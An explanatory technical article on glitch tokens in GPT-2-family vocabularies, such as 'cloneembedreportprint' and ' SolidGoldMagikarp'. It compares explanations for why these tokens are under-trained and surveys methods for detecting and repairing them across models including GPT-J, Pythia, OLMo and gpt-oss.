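Rumbelow and Watkins had suggested a simpler explanation, that the embeddings stay close to their random starting values, which differed between the models. This fits GPT-J, where the input rows of unseen tokens receive no corrections. It doesn't fit a tied model well, because those rows move throughout training.

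GPT2-small has tied embeddings like GPT2-xl, yet " externalToEVA", "quickShip" and " TheNitrome" are among the tokens closest to its centroid. The shared drift can explain why such tokens cluster, but Nanda's account doesn't predict whether the cluster is closer to the centroid than an average token, because that depends on where training put all the other tokens.

The published lists also contain a clue about absorption. All but five of the 20 tokens farthest from the centroid in GPT2-xl are single bytes. The other five are "rawdownload", "embedreportprint", "reportprint", " RandomRedditor" and " TheNitrome". These five, and the three strings near the centroid in GPT2-small, are all intermediates of longer tokens. The corresponding GPT-J list also includes complete strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", "EStreamFrame" and "PsyNetMessage".

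This is the pattern to expect if GPT-2 had seen the complete strings in training and GPT-J mostly hadn't. The lists are short, so a complete string missing from one could have fallen just outside the cutoff. But the longest button-text token fits the same pattern, since it is missing from the GPT2-xl list, while in GPT-J it lies near the centroid, close to the tokens that look entirely untrained.

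### Searching OpenWebText

*A New Class of Glitch Tokens* (Lao Mein, 2024) argues for absorption and calls the tokens "BPE subtoken artifacts". For evidence, Lao Mein searched OpenWebText for glitch tokens and prompted GPT-2 to find out what usually surrounded them.

The first example was " practition", token 17629, which Rumbelow and Watkins had found puzzling. The vocabulary also contains " practitioner" and " practitioners", so the tokenizer normally uses one of those instead. OpenWebText had only 13 examples of the shorter token, mostly from misspellings, unusual forms such as "practitioning" and words broken across lines.

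One of the misspellings, " practitionerr", shows how an intermediate token can remain in the output instead of being merged into a longer one. The tokenizer splits it into " practition" and "err" rather than " practitioner" and "r", because the merge that makes "err" is much earlier in the list than the one that makes " practitioner", so the tokenizer applies it first. Stray characters attached to button text could occasionally expose a shorter token in a similar way.

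Only some fragments misfire. Lao Mein found that "ortunately" behaved like a glitch token, while the more frequent " volunte" did not. The relevant measure is how often the fragment remains a separate token, which can't be inferred from the frequency of the full word.

Lao Mein doubts that OpenAI excluded most glitch tokens from training, and promised to argue the point in the next post. LessWrong's index dates the post with that promise to 20 September 2024 and Lao Mein's catalogue of glitch tokens to the following day. In April 2025 the catalogue was still the newest post on Lao Mein's profile, and there was no separate post on exclusion.

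A plain search for "reportprint" also finds every complete run of the six labels, because the run contains those letters. Tokenizing the text first and then counting index 30897 avoids this. A low count for the four shorter tokens would fit both removal and absorption, so the count for token 30906 is needed to tell them apart.

Even that number would be weaker evidence here than for a username. People type usernames, so any reasonable copy of a Reddit-linked page will contain them. The run-together labels probably arose when software stripped the tags from a page, and the makers of OpenWebText had to extract the text again. Their software could have put spaces between the labels, or dropped the buttons altogether, on pages where OpenAI's produced the full string. The string's presence in OpenWebText would support the absorption account, but its absence would be only weak evidence against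 it.

### Detecting under-trained tokens from the weights

Land and Bartolo avoid the need for the training text. Their method looks for traces of neglect in the model's own numbers and has three steps:

1. **Analyse the tokenizer.** A program turns each token into text and tokenizes that text again. If the original index doesn't come back, ordinary text can't produce the token, and the method sets it aside. It also sets aside fragments of characters that don't form valid text. The button-text tokens pass, since typing "reportprint" on its own does produce token 30897.
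2. **Rank the rest by an indicator.** For models with separate tables, the indicator is the length of the input embedding, because neglected rows tend to be short. For tied models such as GPT-2, it is the direction of the unembedding.
3. **Confirm by prompting.** The top 2 percent of the ranking go into repetitive prompts that would make a model very likely to produce an ordinary token. A candidate counts as confirmed if its probability stays below 1 percent in all of them.

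The indicator for tied models needs a few tokens that are known to be unused, such as bytes that never occur in valid text. If *r* is the average of their unembeddings and *u* is the unembedding of the token under test, the indicator is the cosine distance:

1 − (u · r) / (|u| |r|)

It is zero when the two point in exactly the same direction, whatever their lengths. Because unused tokens drift in the same way, a token that points in the same direction as the known unused ones has probably gone unused too.

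Land and Bartolo checked the indicators on OLMo v1.7, a model whose training text is public. The indicators tracked how often each token appeared in that text, from tokens that never appeared to the most common ones. The researchers prompted the model with all 49,575 eligible tokens and confirmed 191 as under-trained. The top 2 percent ranked by the indicators, 993 tokens, included 175 of those 191.

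The two researchers' published examples for GPT-2 are "reportprint", "embedreportprint", "InstoreAndOnline", " externalToEVA" and " RandomRedditor", all of which are intermediates. They chose the examples by hand, so the absence of the other three button-text tokens means little.

The most famous glitch token is " SolidGoldMagikarp", the complete username. The method confirmed it as under-trained in GPT-J and in Phi-2, a Microsoft model with the same vocabulary, but not in GPT-2. It apparently appeared in GPT-2's training text often enough to pass the test.

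### The same vocabulary on different text

Several developers borrowed a vocabulary and trained on their own text, so the results for other models are close to an experiment on the mismatch explanation.

| Model | Vocabulary built for | Training text | Confirmed / tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 | WebText | 49 / 999 |
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | WebText | 67 / 999 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | Microsoft's own mix | 103 / 999 |
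| GPT-J | GPT-2 | the Pile | 200 / 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX, from the Pile | the Pile | 10 / 993 |
| Pythia 6.7B | GPT-NeoX, from the Pile | the Pile | 14 / 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX, from the Pile | a different open collection | 178 / 993 |

GPT-J and GPT-NeoX both trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. Land and Bartolo found 200 glitch tokens in GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's vocabulary, and 10 in GPT-NeoX, whose vocabulary is almost the same size but was built from the Pile. They found 178 in OLMo, which uses the Pile vocabulary but trained on other text. They conclude that, apart from vocabulary size, the number of glitch tokens depends most on how closely the tokenizer's text matches the model's.

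The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The models differ in size, and GPT-NeoX and Pythia don't apply weight decay to unused embeddings, which makes neglected tokens harder to recognise by the length of their embeddings. But Land and Bartolo found that the indicator still worked well in those models, and such details can't easily explain differences of more than tenfold.

GPT-2 falls between the matched and the mismatched models. Absorption alone would produce some under-trained tokens even with identical texts, as happened with " affidav" and " taxp" in GPT-NeoX. GPT-2 may also have had a smaller mismatch. Its control characters, including the tab, appear untrained, and Land and Bartolo take this as a sign that OpenAI processed the training text differently from the text users later typed. But those characters are in the vocabulary by design, so their apparent lack of training doesn't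 explain how "rawdownload" got there.

The counts also suggest a simpler explanation than closeness to the centroid for why GPT-J did poorly when Rumbelow and Watkins asked the models to repeat glitch tokens. GPT-J had three times as many confirmed under-trained tokens as GPT-2 XL, so it may have failed more often because it had learned fewer of the tokens. Its closeness to the centroid would then be another symptom of too little training on them.

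### Detection and repair since 2024

Later methods detect glitch tokens by other symptoms. In 2024, Li and colleagues studied 182,517 tokens across seven models and built a detector called GlitchHunter, according to *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026). GlitchHunter links tokens with similar embeddings into a graph and searches the graph for dense clusters. This is a systematic way to find clusters like those Rumbelow and Watkins found by accident.

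*Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) describes two successors. GlitchProber detects unusual attention patterns and middle-layer activity while the model processes a token. GlitchMiner searches for tokens that leave the model most uncertain about what comes next. It measures this uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one output has all the probability and largest when every output is equally likely.

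Entropy works well for detecting tokens like " guiActiveUn", which produced several unrelated answers at temperature 0. It should be less sensitive to confident failures, such as text-davinci-002's answer "dis" for " SolidGoldMagikarp", where the entropy was close to zero.

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* also found groups of ethically troubling vocabulary in the output weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B that appear to have been too common in training. It distinguishes these from glitch tokens, which occurred too rarely to form stable embeddings. The button text was very probably common enough in the tokenizer's training text to get five entries, but then rare as separate tokens in the model's training text.

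*GlitchPatch* (October 2026) repairs glitch tokens without changing the model's weights. It uses "local retokenization", which means cutting the same text into different tokens. For the button text, the obvious replacement for token 30899 would be four familiar words, "clone", "embed", "report" and "print". GPT-J's perfect score on nonsense strings, which reach it as short, familiar pieces, suggests that this substitution could restore copying.

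Prevention has to happen earlier. Land and Bartolo recommend processing text the same way for the tokenizer, training and use, and checking for under-trained tokens after a small trial run. They also raise the idea of limiting how much one document can contribute to a merge. They had traced several odd tokens in StarCoder2, a code-writing model, to single files in its published tokenizer data.

A limit per document would not have stopped the button text, which presumably appeared once on each of many pages, but a limit per website might have. Another technique they mention, BPE-dropout, randomly skips some merges during training, so the model would sometimes process "reportprint" or "rawdownload" as separate tokens and could learn them.

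### Newer vocabularies

OpenAI replaced the GPT-2 vocabulary for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the new vocabulary had different glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models older than GPT-4o mishandled many tokens, such as " ForCanBeConverted" and "$PostalCodesNL". Meta and Alibaba extended the GPT-4 vocabulary for Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, and " ForCanBeConverted" was under-trained in their models too, much as GPT-J had inherited the button-text tokens. GPT-4o uses another vocabulary, with under-trained tokens that seem to come from Chinese advertisements.

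Newer models also have glitch tokens. LessWrong's index lists a post from 25 January 2025 by a user named henry on anomalous tokens in the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and r1. *What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data*, by fi-le, reports that about 936 tokens in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss have unusually short embeddings. It suggests that these tokens never occurred in training and that weight decay shrank their embeddings. A commenter objected that developers normally exempt embeddings from weight decay. Even without weight decay, the tokens could have been absent from training, since an embedding that starts short and is never trained stays short.

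None of the five button-text strings is among Land and Bartolo's examples for the later OpenAI vocabularies. A short list of examples can't show that the strings are gone, but this is easy to check with tiktoken, the software library in which OpenAI publishes these vocabularies. If tiktoken encodes "cloneembedreportprint" as one number, the string is still a token; otherwise the model receives it as several smaller pieces, and the old token 30899 is no longer used.
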